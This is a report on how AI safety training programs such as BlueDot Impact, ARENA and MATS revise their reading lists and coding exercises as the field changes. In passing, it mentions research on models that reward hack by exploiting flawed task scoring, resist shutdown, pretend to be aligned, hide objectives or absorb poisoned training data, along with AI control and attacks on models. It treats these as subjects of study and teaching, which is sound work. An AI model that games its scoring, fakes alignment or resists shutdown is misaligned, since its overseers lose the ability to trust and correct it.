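# Keeping AI alignment training curricula current as tools and models change

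## What the programs teach and how their materials go out of date

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they don't. People who want to work in the field often train outside universities, at small organizations that run reading courses, coding bootcamps and research fellowships. Three of the best known are BlueDot Impact, ARENA and MATS. BlueDot lists ARENA and MATS among the programs its alumni go on to, some ARENA alumni continue to MATS, and MATS describes its ideal applicant as someone who already knows what a BlueDot course teaches. All three admit people in cohorts, groups that take a program together, usually with a start and an end date.

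### The three programs in late 2026

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free, 30-hour online course that participants take over six days or six weeks. Each day or week, they spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call led by an AI safety expert. The course suits researchers, engineers and people early in their careers who know roughly how developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its material is mostly a reading list with short written exercises. Every participant has to finish the core readings, which are texts or videos, while further reading is optional. The course outline in BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI* has six units and gives a time estimate for most items, such as 50 minutes on feeding a model good data or an hour on how one company (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta)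 tests its models for safety. BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses* allows student societies, workplaces and other groups to copy and adapt the resource lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents, so old versions can keep circulating long after BlueDot has revised its own.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time coding course of four to five weeks in London. Its ninth cohort ran from October 5 to November 6, 2026. ARENA planned for about 30 participants and covers their travel, housing and meals. It asks applicants for good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Of the 26 people who finished the eighth cohort in June, ARENA counted twelve who held or were pursuing doctorates and eight with earlier experience in AI safety. An optional first week covers neural networks. The next three weeks cover the internals of language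 models, reinforcement learning and testing models, one week each, and the last week is for a project. On most days participants work in pairs through an exercise set, a notebook of explained coding tasks with tests and solutions that usually takes one or two days. All five chapters of the material are free online (Classmethod, *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, 2026), so a fault in a notebook also reaches people who study alone and other programs that borrow it.

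MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is a research fellowship with hardly any syllabus. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London on their own research project under an experienced mentor, whose current research agenda takes the place of teaching material. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. A research manager helps when a project stalls, and workshops and seminars are the nearest thing to lessons. In its advice to applicants, MATS discourages people who mainly want "a structured curriculum with clear assignments". Applicants need no earlier experience in AI safety, though the ideal candidate for technical work has already done research, generally at postgraduate level. Fellows on the 12-week program receive $1,600 a week. The autumn 2026 cohort finished on December 4, and the next one starts on January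 19, 2027.

### What participants learn to do

Most of the vocabulary comes from ARENA's weekly units. The first covers interpretability, research that explains a model's behavior by studying its internal computations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers before it produces the next word. A hook is code that reads or changes these numbers at a chosen point in the model. A participant can use one hook to record what a layer computes while the model reads a true sentence, then use another to insert those values while the model reads a false one and see whether the answer changes. TransformerLens is a widely taught Python library (a package of ready-made code) for placing hooks in language models. Participants also learn about the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained to split a model's internal activity into features that can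 be read separately. This helps because a single number inside a model is often involved in many unrelated things.

Much of this work is replication, or reproducing a published result with one's own code. ARENA's sample exercise follows a paper on how a model completes a sentence with the right name. For example, given "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom handed the keys to", the model should supply "Ann". Participants find the parts of the network that do this and check by experiment that those parts matter.

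The next week covers reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The methods differ in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a sum with the known result or by running the model's code against tests. Developers use RLVR heavily for reasoning models, which are language models that learn to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. ARENA added RLVR to its material only in 2026, as part of a large expansion.

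The third week covers evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Participants first build a simple one, a set of multiple-choice questions. Then they move on to agents, which are language models that take a series of actions with tools to complete a task. An agent might run a command, read the error message, edit a file and try again. Agents are harder to test because they can succeed or fail in many ways. The final week's project is a research sprint, a short, self-contained piece of research that usually takes about a week.

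Coding assistants, which are AI tools that write or edit code on request, have changed the work in all of these weeks because they can now do many of the exercises. ARENA used to recommend working without them. *New ARENA material* (2026), which announced the latest exercise sets, leans toward letting more people use language models to move quickly and write out only the exercises that seem worth the effort.

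### Three ways the material ages

In its report on the May and June 2026 cohort, ARENA wrote that state-of-the-art techniques in AI safety "can become obsolete within a matter of months". ARENA gave the same warning in its report on the previous cohort, and added that it hoped to hire a full-time content developer to keep up. The warning is the curriculum maintainers' judgment rather than a measurement, and it can't apply to everything they teach. Participants in the same cohort spent a day building GPT-2, a model from 2019, from scratch, and one of them reported learning months of work in a few hours. Material that does go out of date does so in different ways, which need very different repairs, so a maintainer has to know which one applies.

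The simplest case is code that stops running. An exercise may depend on many libraries, each with its own release schedule, and when one renames a function, the notebook can halt on its first line. *New ARENA material* promises participants tested notebooks so that they lose no time to broken imports, old library versions and model endpoints that no longer work. (An endpoint is the address through which a program sends requests to a model on a company's servers.) It is worse when the code still runs but its output changes. A new release might alter a default setting, so that a correct solution gives slightly different numbers from those in the notebook. A participant who sees the mismatch will probably suspect their own work and may lose an hour checking it.

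In either case the lesson is sound, but the code needs fixing. The maintainer can use version pinning, which specifies the exact library versions an exercise uses so that later releases cannot change it, or a compatibility layer, which is code that lets programs written for an old version of a library run on a new one. Neither method helps with a retired endpoint, because the model runs on the provider's machines. The maintainer has to choose another model and check whether the exercise still shows the same thing.

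Course material can also go out of date when its code still runs but its findings no longer describe current models. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave a horizon of around 110 minutes for o3, then one of the strongest models, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024. A course could have taught those figures in good faith, but o3 soon fell behind newer models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities of public models that bear on AI research were rising fast and becoming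 harder to measure. A lesson that still gives 110 minutes as the state of the art is therefore wrong.

Even a doubling every seven months dates a figure quickly. If a horizon doubles every $d$ months, it grows in a year by a factor of

$$2^{12/d}$$

which is about 3.3 when $d = 7$. A reading list that its editors revise once a year could thus describe models with less than a third of the current horizon. Even in the 19 weeks between the start of ARENA's eighth cohort and the start of its ninth, a horizon growing at that rate would lengthen by about half.

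Instructors need to present these numbers carefully. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any two hours of intellectual work. The doubling time is also more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, but there was not enough data to test this.

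The fix is to correct the claim and date it, and the rest of the lesson can often stay. METR's measurement method is as teachable as it was in 2025, and a participant who understands it can read next year's figure without help. Some corrections are very small. The call for applicants to the ninth cohort still includes a promise to show people how to use "GPT-3 and 4" to speed up their learning, and those models date from 2020 and 2023. Changing that takes a minute, but somebody has to notice it first, because it won't make any of the notebooks fail.

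Material can also go out of date because researchers move on from its subject. It may still be accurate and run without errors, yet be a poor use of a week. BlueDot's alignment course once had a week on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed systems are, and a later version left it out. A course has to replace a subject like this with another, because editing the readings would not make them more useful to someone about to work on language models.

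This is the hardest of the three to diagnose, because a subject rarely becomes outdated at a definite moment. For example, one participant in ARENA's eighth cohort asked whether interpretability should get less weight now that industry priorities are shifting. Yet nine of the 26 chose the interpretability week as their favorite, more than chose any other. Both pieces of evidence are weak, since the doubt came from one person and people can enjoy a topic even if they can't find work in it.

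The work mentors want done is probably a better guide, and MATS publishes it for each cohort. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the group of mentors from Anthropic listed "model internals" among its subjects, so interpretability had hardly been abandoned. The group also listed AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to), scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot easily check) and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it). ARENA's participants asked for more on these last three subjects. When mentors and participants agree like this, a maintainer has a fair case for adding a subject. The case for removing one takes longer to build, since one cohort's list of projects is not enough evidence.

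The three faults also differ in how soon anyone notices them. A broken import shows up on the first run, so a maintainer may fix it first and spend a day restoring an exercise whose result no longer holds or whose subject few people still study. Maintainers can save time by first checking whether researchers still work on the subject, then whether the finding holds for a current model, and only then which library changed.

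## Revising a reading list between cohorts

Outdated readings don't produce errors the way outdated code can, so a reading list's maintainer has to learn about them from readers or from following the field. BlueDot Impact left the fullest public record of how one program does this. It started rounds of its alignment course in March and June 2024, and after each it published its ratings, attendance and mistakes. BlueDot has since replaced that course with Technical AI Safety, and has written far less about how it revises the new one.

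### Finding the weak readings

In 2024 BlueDot started a new round every three or four months and revised the course in between. Participants rated each reading out of 5 on the course website and could add a comment. Staff identified the readings with the lowest average ratings, read the comments, looked for substitutes and changed the sessions that needed it. The next cohorts then rated the readings in the revised course. BlueDot also surveyed everyone it had accepted, including people who had dropped out, because a bad week of reading may be why someone left.

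The March scores were high. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reported that 91% of core readings averaged above 4.0. The mean core rating was 4.35, from 6,118 ratings. With optional readings included, the mean was 4.27 from 8,400 ratings, which implies that the optional ones alone averaged

$$\frac{8400 \times 4.27 - 6118 \times 4.35}{8400 - 6118} \approx 4.06$$

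So a score of 4.1 was ordinary for an optional reading and rather poor for a core one.

The four lowest-rated readings were *Nvidia: The chip maker that became an AI superpower* (3.7), *What is mechanistic interpretability?* (3.7), *How to get feedback* (3.8) and *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (3.9). BlueDot removed the Nvidia article when it reworked the opening weeks. It kept the other three because it looked for substitutes and found none that taught the same points better. It also publicly asked for a better introduction to interpretability, and seems to have found one. In the version of the 2024 course still online, *Unit 6* opens with *Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability*, and *What is mechanistic interpretability?* is now one of 21 optional readings.

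A low score therefore led only to a search for alternatives. A reading stayed if the search found nothing better, so a dull text on a necessary point could remain on the list for several rounds.

The comments showed that about as many people gave very low ratings because a reading was too easy as because it was too hard, and Jones concluded that the level was about right. That is plausible for a course with a mixed intake, although the same pattern would appear if the course suited only people in the middle. One participant gave most of the remaining very low ratings. Averages can hide this, and a maintainer who replaced readings because of a few one-star votes might have been redesigning the course for one person.

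Few optional readings had more than 20 recorded readers, except those that had once been core or were used in an exercise. Jones therefore decided to spend most of the editing effort on the core list, but acknowledged that those 20 might be the most engaged people on the course and that others might read without ticking the box.

BlueDot Impact's staff often improved activities while the March course was running, so BlueDot told discussion leaders in its *Template Session Plan* to copy them just before each meeting. In one session, a web interface for exploring the features of a sparse autoencoder confused some participants. BlueDot added guidance and reordered the activities, and most of the confusion disappeared. Before the June round, it also replaced individual readings to keep up with three months of progress in the field, and it planned to continue updating the course week by week.

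### What changed in June 2024

The larger changes were to the sessions. In March, participants had started with a week of reading on machine learning, with no discussion, alongside their icebreaker call. BlueDot Impact found that people confused the two, so it dropped the extra week. It moved the essential reading into session 1 and made material optional if later sessions did not need it. To keep the workload even, it moved some of session 1 into session 2. The introductory material was still useful, and BlueDot now offers the basics as a two-hour, self-paced course called AI Foundations, which anyone who already knows how language models learn can skip.

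BlueDot also added a session on robustness, unlearning and AI control. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it misbehave, and machine unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. The March course covered neither, although researchers were working on both and participants had asked about them. AI control had been in the governance week, where it fitted badly. BlueDot also wanted to bring the course from seven taught sessions to eight, the number in most of its courses.

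Every reading in the new session averaged above 4, but the course was now a week longer, and BlueDot suspected that it had lost participants as a result. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reported 67% attendance at session 8, down from 71% in March, although a larger share of participants finished a project. The two rounds are hard to compare because the March course had only seven taught sessions after its icebreaker. In the March retrospective, Jones reported 74% attendance at session 7, the last taught session, and 54% at session 8, the first project meeting. Jones did not explain the 71%, which matches neither figure but probably refers to the last taught session, perhaps after a correction to the records.

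Even at face value, four points is not much. Suppose that each round had 200 participants, a number chosen only for illustration. The standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{200} + \frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{200}} \approx 0.046$$

or 4.6 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The March figures also make the extra week look like a weak explanation. Attendance had slipped only from 75% to 74% between sessions 6 and 7, and Jones had argued then that one session more or less made little difference to the comparison with earlier courses. At that rate, an eighth session should have cost about one point. The June intake may simply have been less committed, or the new session may have put people off in a way that a familiar one would not. BlueDot had no cohorts taking the June course without the new session, so it could not separate these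 explanations.

In the June ratings, session 2, *What is AI alignment?*, was the only one whose readings averaged 4 or less. Some discussion leaders said the course did not make its focus on catastrophic risks clear enough, and BlueDot agreed and blamed session 2. It had made small changes to the session after March and planned bigger ones for the October round. It also decided that the session's learning objectives needed work as well as its readings. New readings would not have helped much while the staff were unsure what the session should teach.

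### Whether to drop AI control

BlueDot Impact judged AI control to be the least relevant topic in the new session and considered removing it. Its reasons were that nothing later in the course built on the topic, there were few good resources on it, and people could pick it up fairly easily afterwards.

Demand for AI control then grew, and BlueDot now advertises it as a subject in Technical AI Safety. *Unit 4* of a more general BlueDot Impact course also includes an introduction to control as core reading, alongside texts on alignment and security. MAIA, a student group at MIT, has two texts on control in its core list, both by Redwood Research, which developed the idea. ARENA has added control to its material, and the Anthropic mentors at MATS listed it for their autumn 2026 fellows. As far as the public lists show, BlueDot never removed the reading on control, since the 2024 course is still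 online and still includes it.

The argument from course structure was accurate, and perhaps still is. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* lists the current readings for the section after control, which cover AI-enabled coups, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. None of these obviously requires the control readings. BlueDot seems to have accepted that a subject can belong in a survey course even if no later lesson depends on it.

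The shortage of resources did not last. In 2024, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* had a single core reading on control, a research paper less than a year old when the session began. By May 2026, the unit had two introductory pieces in its core list, *Using Dangerous AI, But Safely?* and *Introduction to AI Control*, and an optional interview with Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research. Researchers in a new area usually publish papers before anyone writes explanations for beginners. When a subject looks promising but has no good introduction, course organizers can write one. BlueDot had already done so for scalable oversight, and participants in the March round particularly liked the result.

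The claim that people could learn AI control later has held up best. A technical reader can still get the main idea from an hour or so of reading. But that also means including it adds little to the reading list, and a newcomer who has never heard of it won't know to look for it.

All three reasons concerned the course and its materials, and they left out what turned out to matter most, which was whether research teams would soon want people who knew the subject. Nobody could have been sure of that demand in 2024, though a few conversations with people who were hiring or mentoring might have given a hint.

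### The 2025 redesign

In September 2024, BlueDot Impact's *Modular AI Safety courses proposal* described a course structure that would be easier to revise. The alignment and governance courses shared almost two-thirds of their content, but staff reviewed feedback and updated similar sessions separately for each. The proposal would move the shared introduction into one self-paced course and the projects into another, leaving about four weeks of specialized material. Staff would then have to update the introduction only once, and they could build new courses more quickly. Jones thought of the idea while redesigning the same introductory sessions yet again for a planned course on AI regulation.

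BlueDot called this a proposal rather than a plan, but parts of it soon appeared. By late December 2024, people admitted to a short version of the alignment course were taking a separate introduction first. BlueDot then announced the final round of its *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, run under the older name AI Safety Fundamentals, for February 24, 2025.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model whose results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning surprised even experts. BlueDot Impact concluded that the pace of AI progress had changed and that its courses were not comprehensive enough for what was coming. To rethink the content, its staff interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety and read published work on strategy. They asked how soon AI might pose major risks, how costly it would be to keep under control, how quickly dangerous abilities would spread, whether AI would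 favor attackers or defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before they acted.

These questions are much broader than whether a given text still deserves its place, and the answers conflicted. People who worried most about malicious users tended to favor central government control over AI. Others feared a concentration of power, and wanted development spread widely while society became more resilient. BlueDot did not choose between them. It organized its new courses around defense in depth, the practice in fields such as nuclear power and aviation of stacking independent safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. BlueDot described five layers:

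- preventing the training of dangerous models
- detecting dangerous capabilities and actions
- constraining what a dangerous model can do
- withstanding the harm that gets through
- adapting society to advanced AI

BlueDot placed technical safety work in at least the layers for detecting and constraining.

The framework works well for finding gaps, because a maintainer can go through the layers and see which have no course. It is less useful for deciding what to remove, because almost any text on AI safety belongs in some layer. It also doesn't settle how many hours each subject should get. BlueDot expected fierce disagreement about how thick each layer should be, which for a curriculum means disagreement about those hours.

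BlueDot also departed from its plan for four foundational tracks, in AGI strategy, AI governance, technical AI safety and defensive engineering. By 2026 it was running the first three and a biosecurity course, but it listed no defensive engineering course. In 2024 BlueDot could replace a single reading within a week, but it planned to launch the redesigned courses in late 2025, about a year after the announcement that prompted them.

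### The 2024 sessions and the current course

The 2024 alignment course had eight taught sessions and four project sessions. The current Technical AI Safety course has six units. The table shows where each subject went and lists one recent reading or resource from the new unit.

| 2024 session | Where the subject is now | A recent reading there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI and the years ahead | Mostly in AGI Strategy and The Future of AI | Outside the technical course |
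| 2. What is AI alignment? | Unit 1, The technical challenge with AI | *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) |
| 3. RLHF, and 4. Scalable oversight | Unit 2, Training safer models | *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (January 2025) |
| 5. Robustness, unlearning and control | Unit 5, Minimising harm | *Constitutional Classifiers* (early 2025) |
| 6. Mechanistic interpretability | Unit 4, Understanding AI | *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) |
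| 7. Technical governance approaches | Unit 3, Detecting danger, and the Frontier AI Governance course | System card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025, optional) |
| 8. Contributing to AI safety | Unit 6, Start contributing | A planning exercise |
| 9–12. Project | Technical AI Safety Project Sprint, a separate 30-hour program | Work with a mentor |

BlueDot Impact kept the basic arguments in its introduction to alignment and changed the evidence. In 2024, the introduction was *Unit 2* and had seven core readings. Two of them, *What is AI alignment?* and *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, were still core in January 2026, when the introduction was *Unit 1* and had six. The second is a 2021 essay that predates ChatGPT. It stayed on the list because its explanation of why training can produce a model with the wrong goals doesn't depend on any particular model. BlueDot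 paired it with METR's report on frontier models that exploit flaws in how a task is scored, so readers now see the argument together with a recent case. BlueDot also cut the optional list from 20 titles to four, which was sensible if few people were reading them.

RLHF no longer has its own session in BlueDot Impact's course. In January 2026, *Unit 2* included a 15-minute section called "RLHF and its limits", with three readings, and scalable oversight became part of the same unit. By April, the unit had one core text on scalable oversight, *Can we scale human feedback for complex AI tasks?*, and the readings on two approaches had become optional. In one approach, AI systems debate each other in front of a judge, and in the other, a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The unit also covers subjects that the 2024 session titles did not mention. One participant's notes on the 2025 course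 describe filtering a model's training data and research on how a small amount of poisoned data can affect models of any size.

BlueDot's interpretability list shows most clearly how it replaces readings. Its 2024 session had five core texts, and only *Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability* is still core. Two others are now optional, including *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critical essay from 2023. By July 2026, the four core readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* included a newer critique, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, from 2025. BlueDot kept a skeptical view in the core list but changed the text that presents it. A maintainer could record the purpose of each reading, such as criticizing the field, because it is much easier to search for a recent critique than for a text that resembles the old one.

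The rest of that unit is more practical than its predecessor. In April 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* included an hour of reading on probes, on whether a model's written reasoning can help people monitor it, and on auditing a model for hidden objectives. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal numbers to predict something, such as whether a statement is false. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* from 2023 had a paper on probes in its core list. The 2024 list had no reading with probes in its title, but the 2026 list has an introduction to them and an application. Old lists are worth keeping, along with the reasons for each removal, because a subject that leaves a syllabus can come back.

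Participants in both 2024 rounds complained that interpretability was hard and that the readings took longer than BlueDot estimated, and several suggested two sessions instead of one. The 2024 session had two hours of reading in one block. The current unit splits the subject in two, with 35 minutes of reading on how models work before the hour on practice. The split addresses the complaints, though BlueDot has not said that they led to it.

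Evaluations gained the most space. In 2024 they came under technical governance, whose guiding question was how to measure and reduce the risks of releasing a model. Now they have a whole unit, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*. In March 2026 it had four core readings on evaluations, including a 2025 piece on whether models that resisted being shut down were protecting themselves or had received ambiguous instructions. Participants then study one company's safety testing. The unit points them to AI Lab Watch and to responsible scaling policies, in which companies say what safeguards they will require as their models become more capable.

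The section "Assuming harm" replaced the 2024 unit on minimizing harm and kept control as a topic. On robustness, the 2024 readings included a paper on attacks that work against many models, while the new section has two readings on defenses, covering filters on a model's inputs and outputs. The new section omits the two texts on unlearning.

### Changes in 2026 and the missing log

BlueDot Impact kept editing the course during 2026. "RLHF and its limits" was a section title in January, but the May outline of Unit 2 had no section of that name. The material may have moved into "Teaching AI right from wrong", since BlueDot still listed RLHF among the course's subjects in late November. Unit 6 ended in January with an item called "Make a plan", which by May had become "Create your 1-pager", with an hour set aside for it. Another version of the outline puts interpretability before evaluations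 and includes a section on monitoring AI after release. The May outline reverses the two units and has no section with that title. The other version is undated, so it's impossible to tell which order BlueDot tried first.

BlueDot Impact does not appear to publish a log of changes to its readings. In 2024 it announced and explained each of the June revisions in a post, and its *Blog* for that year has several more posts about the alignment course. No title in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) or among its posts from April to mid-November looks like a curriculum retrospective. In that period it wrote about its expense policy, how to lead a discussion and a four-day experimental event. Almost all of its course software is on GitHub, where anyone can inspect changes to the code, but its guidance for outside groups doesn't mention a history of the readings.

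Someone is still responsible for keeping the course current. In 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed an opening for a Technical AI Safety program lead, whose duties included updating the technical content as research evolves. The lack of a log matters more to people outside BlueDot. In fall 2025, TAISI, an AI safety group in Toronto, ran a fellowship on what it called almost a copy of BlueDot's alignment curriculum. Seven of its eight weekly subjects were the same as in 2024. If BlueDot later removes a reading, it will stay in a copy like this until someone compares the two lists. Without a log, that person won't know whether BlueDot found the text wrong, too difficult or too long.

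Groups that run BlueDot's course can track some of the changes to its reading list themselves. BlueDot has left its 2023 and 2024 courses online, so anyone can see what changed between major versions. To catch smaller edits, a group can keep a dated copy of the list each time it runs the course and compare it with the live version before the next run. BlueDot could save them most of that work by publishing one line per change with the date, the old and new readings, and the reason.

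### What ratings reveal about a reading's age

Ratings are a good way to find texts that people can't follow or don't enjoy, but a much worse way to find texts that are out of date. Someone new to the field who reads a clear account of an outdated result has little to compare it with and will probably rate it highly. In October 2024, BlueDot's ratings were above 4 in every session but one. Two months later, OpenAI announced o3, and BlueDot decided that its courses needed rebuilding, which nothing in the ratings had suggested.

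Readings can also be rated highly when their relevance is in doubt. The readings on control scored above 4 while BlueDot was considering dropping the subject. In June 2024, the interpretability session had the highest ratings but also drew the most complaints in the final survey, mainly about difficulty. The average ratings alone would have given BlueDot no reason to revise either session.

A low score is ambiguous too. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper on how much computing power developers use to train models, was one of the lowest-rated readings in March 2024, at 3.9. Its figures were bound to become outdated, but participants may have marked it down because it was dense or because they couldn't see what it had to do with alignment, and the score doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Format also affects scores. Core videos averaged 4.5 against 4.3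 for core readings overall, so replacing an old article with a video may raise the score even if the video's claims are no more current.

End-of-course ratings also leave out people who dropped out. By session 7 in March 2024, a quarter of participants were no longer attending, and those who found the material dated or unhelpful may have been among the first to leave.

A falling score is somewhat more informative if the text has not changed and other readings' scores hold steady, though the new cohort may just have a different background. A more direct check is to ask the discussion leaders, who on BlueDot's current course are AI safety experts. Before each round, a maintainer could ask them which readings they would no longer give to a new colleague, and why. Some texts need this check far more often than others. The 2021 essay on why alignment could be hard might need it once a year, whereas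 a system card describes a single model and needs it whenever the developer releases the next one.

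## Turning new research into coding exercises

An exercise set takes much longer to replace than a reading, because someone first has to get the research working in code. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, has written or assembled much of its material. By 2024 he was making new sets by finding existing code, reproducing the result, and dividing the reproduction into tasks. He worked this way on three interpretability sets, which cover how a model picks the right name to finish a sentence, how models pack many features into few numbers, and how function vectors can carry a task from one prompt to another.

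### From a paper to a set of tasks

McDougall starts from someone else's code, ideally a self-contained notebook that displays its results. The name-completion set started from a demonstration notebook by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, and the feature-packing set from one that Anthropic had released with its paper. Function vectors took more work. He learned the basics of nnsight, a library for reading and changing a model's internal values, from a demonstration notebook, but he had to reproduce most of the paper from its text. He was collaborating with some of its authors, so he could ask them when something was unclear.

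He then reproduces the main results in his own notebook, which later becomes the exercise set. He doesn't attempt a full replication, and he borrows code wherever he can. When something puzzles him, he works it out and writes an explanation between the blocks of code. He puts nearly all the code into functions with plenty of comments, because participants will read them as solutions and because it helps him see where one idea ends and the next begins. For each of the three sets, he did most of this work in one intense weekend.

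In the third step, he goes back through the notebook and asks what he had to know to write each piece. Each exercise should test one of those ideas. For the name-completion set, he had written several versions of path patching, a technique that swaps the values passing along one route through a model and leaves the rest unchanged. Some versions were complicated, so the exercises begin with the simplest, in which the route runs directly from one component to the model's final internal values.

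Early drafts of the feature-packing set were close to Anthropic's notebook with a few lines deleted for participants to fill in. Later drafts moved further from it. For example, the notebook calculated how much of a dimension each feature gets, but the calculation sat inside a function for drawing graphs. The formula is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ and $\hat{W}_i$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. If two features share a single number, one as $+1$ and the other as $-1$, each gets $1/(1+1)$, or half a dimension. A participant who only ran the graphing code would have missed this, so McDougall moved the calculation out and made it an exercise.

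Each section of an exercise set opens with three to six learning objectives. Participants can check their functions with tests, but McDougall wants a section to end with something more satisfying, such as a graph or a surprising answer from a model. Most hints come from places where he got stuck himself. He also used ChatGPT often in 2024, mainly to improve the structure of his functions and to write minor code that participants would not have to produce.

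### How a confusion became an exercise

Suppose a prompt lists some opposites and then gives a new word: "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:". A language model will probably continue with "dry", although nobody has told it what the task is. The function vectors set explores whether the model's internal values at the end of such a prompt contain the task itself. Participants run $n$ prompts of this kind and average the values at a chosen layer:

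$$h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(p_i)$$

Here $a(p_i)$ is the list of values at the end of prompt $p_i$. They then give the model a word such as "loud:" without any examples and add $h$ at the same layer. If $h$ encodes the task, the model becomes more likely to answer "quiet".

McDougall first planned to run the model twice, once to extract $h$ and once to insert it. Then he realized that nnsight could do both in a single run. The example prompts and the bare word go through the model side by side. At the chosen layer, the code averages the values from the examples and adds that average to the bare word's values. The remaining layers then process the result.

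The difference between the two versions confused him, so he drew a diagram of each. He kept the separate steps as the first exercises and added one where participants rewrite their own code to do everything in one run. A polished version of the diagram went into the finished set.

Someone who had used nnsight for years might have written the single run immediately and never noticed that it was hard to follow, so authors have good reason to take notes while they are still learning a subject. Such notes have limits, since McDougall is an experienced programmer and participants may get stuck where he did not. ARENA needs other people to try an exercise set before a cohort relies on it, and it invited volunteers to do so in its call for the ninth cohort.

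The method suits some subjects better than others. ARENA reported that participants in its eighth cohort often found the evaluation exercises less polished than those of earlier weeks and couldn't tell as quickly whether they were on track. Some wanted to know what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to choose a baseline and when a difference is statistically significant. Writing a test that checks whether a participant's questions measure a model's willingness to deceive, for example, is much harder than writing one that checks whether a function returns the right number. For the evaluations week, ARENA may need worked examples of good and bad evaluations more than extra tests.

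### Choosing what to teach

McDougall had three conditions for a new subject: researchers should be working on it now, participants should learn some theory and a coding skill together, and the exercises should not need a lot of computing power. He exempted foundational material, such as the first chapter and parts of reinforcement learning, from the first condition because it teaches theory that later work depends on. Function vectors met the second condition especially well because participants also learned nnsight. He thought libraries like nnsight were also making the third less restrictive, since they allowed more ambitious exercises than before.

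He turned down causal tracing, a method for finding which internal values a model's answer depends on. He considered its ideas influential, but by 2024 it was no longer a very active area of research. He also doubted that participants would enjoy it, because most of the work lies in carrying out an exact procedure carefully and there are few new ideas to discover on the way. Finally, they would need a model to practice on. The obvious choice was a small one that checks whether brackets balance, which Redwood Research had already studied, but the published analysis was very long and much of it applied only to that model. (These details fit causal scrubbing, a Redwood method for testing explanations of a model, better than causal tracing, so McDougall may have confused the two names.)

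His decision seems right for a five-week course. A participant can learn what an influential method contributed by reading a page, while an exercise set takes at least a day. The last two objections would have applied even if the subject were still active, so a maintainer who checks only whether people are publishing on a topic could end up with a current but tedious exercise.

The conditions are less helpful for deciding what to remove. McDougall applied them to new sets, but a maintainer could also apply them to old ones before each cohort. Taken literally, the first condition would count against the name-completion set, which follows a 2022 paper. ARENA still used that set as its sample exercise when advertising the ninth cohort. The set is arguably foundational now, because participants will need the methods it teaches whatever the current topic is. A maintainer who keeps an old set for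 this reason should write the reason down, since almost any author can argue that their own material is foundational.

### The expansion of early 2026

Shortly after its seventh cohort finished on February 6, 2026, ARENA completed what it called its biggest expansion. McDougall wrote eight exercise sets, three for the interpretability chapter and five for a new chapter called Alignment Science. He put them in a separate branch of ARENA's code repository, where anyone could try them, and planned to merge them into the main version on March 1.

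| Exercise set | Chapter | What participants work from |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Interpretability | Published studies of how models represent truth and deception |
| Activation oracles | Interpretability | A demonstration notebook for models that answer questions about another model's internal values |
| Attribution graphs | Interpretability | Maps of how a model's features influence one another and its output |
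| Emergent misalignment | Alignment Science | Small models that behave badly in general after narrow training |
| Science of misalignment | Alignment Science | Experiments on resisting shutdown and on pretending to be aligned |
| Reasoning model interpretability | Alignment Science | A study of which steps in a model's reasoning matter |
| LLM psychology and persona vectors | Alignment Science | Research on the character a model adopts |
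| Investigator agents | Alignment Science | Petri, a tool in which one AI tests another |

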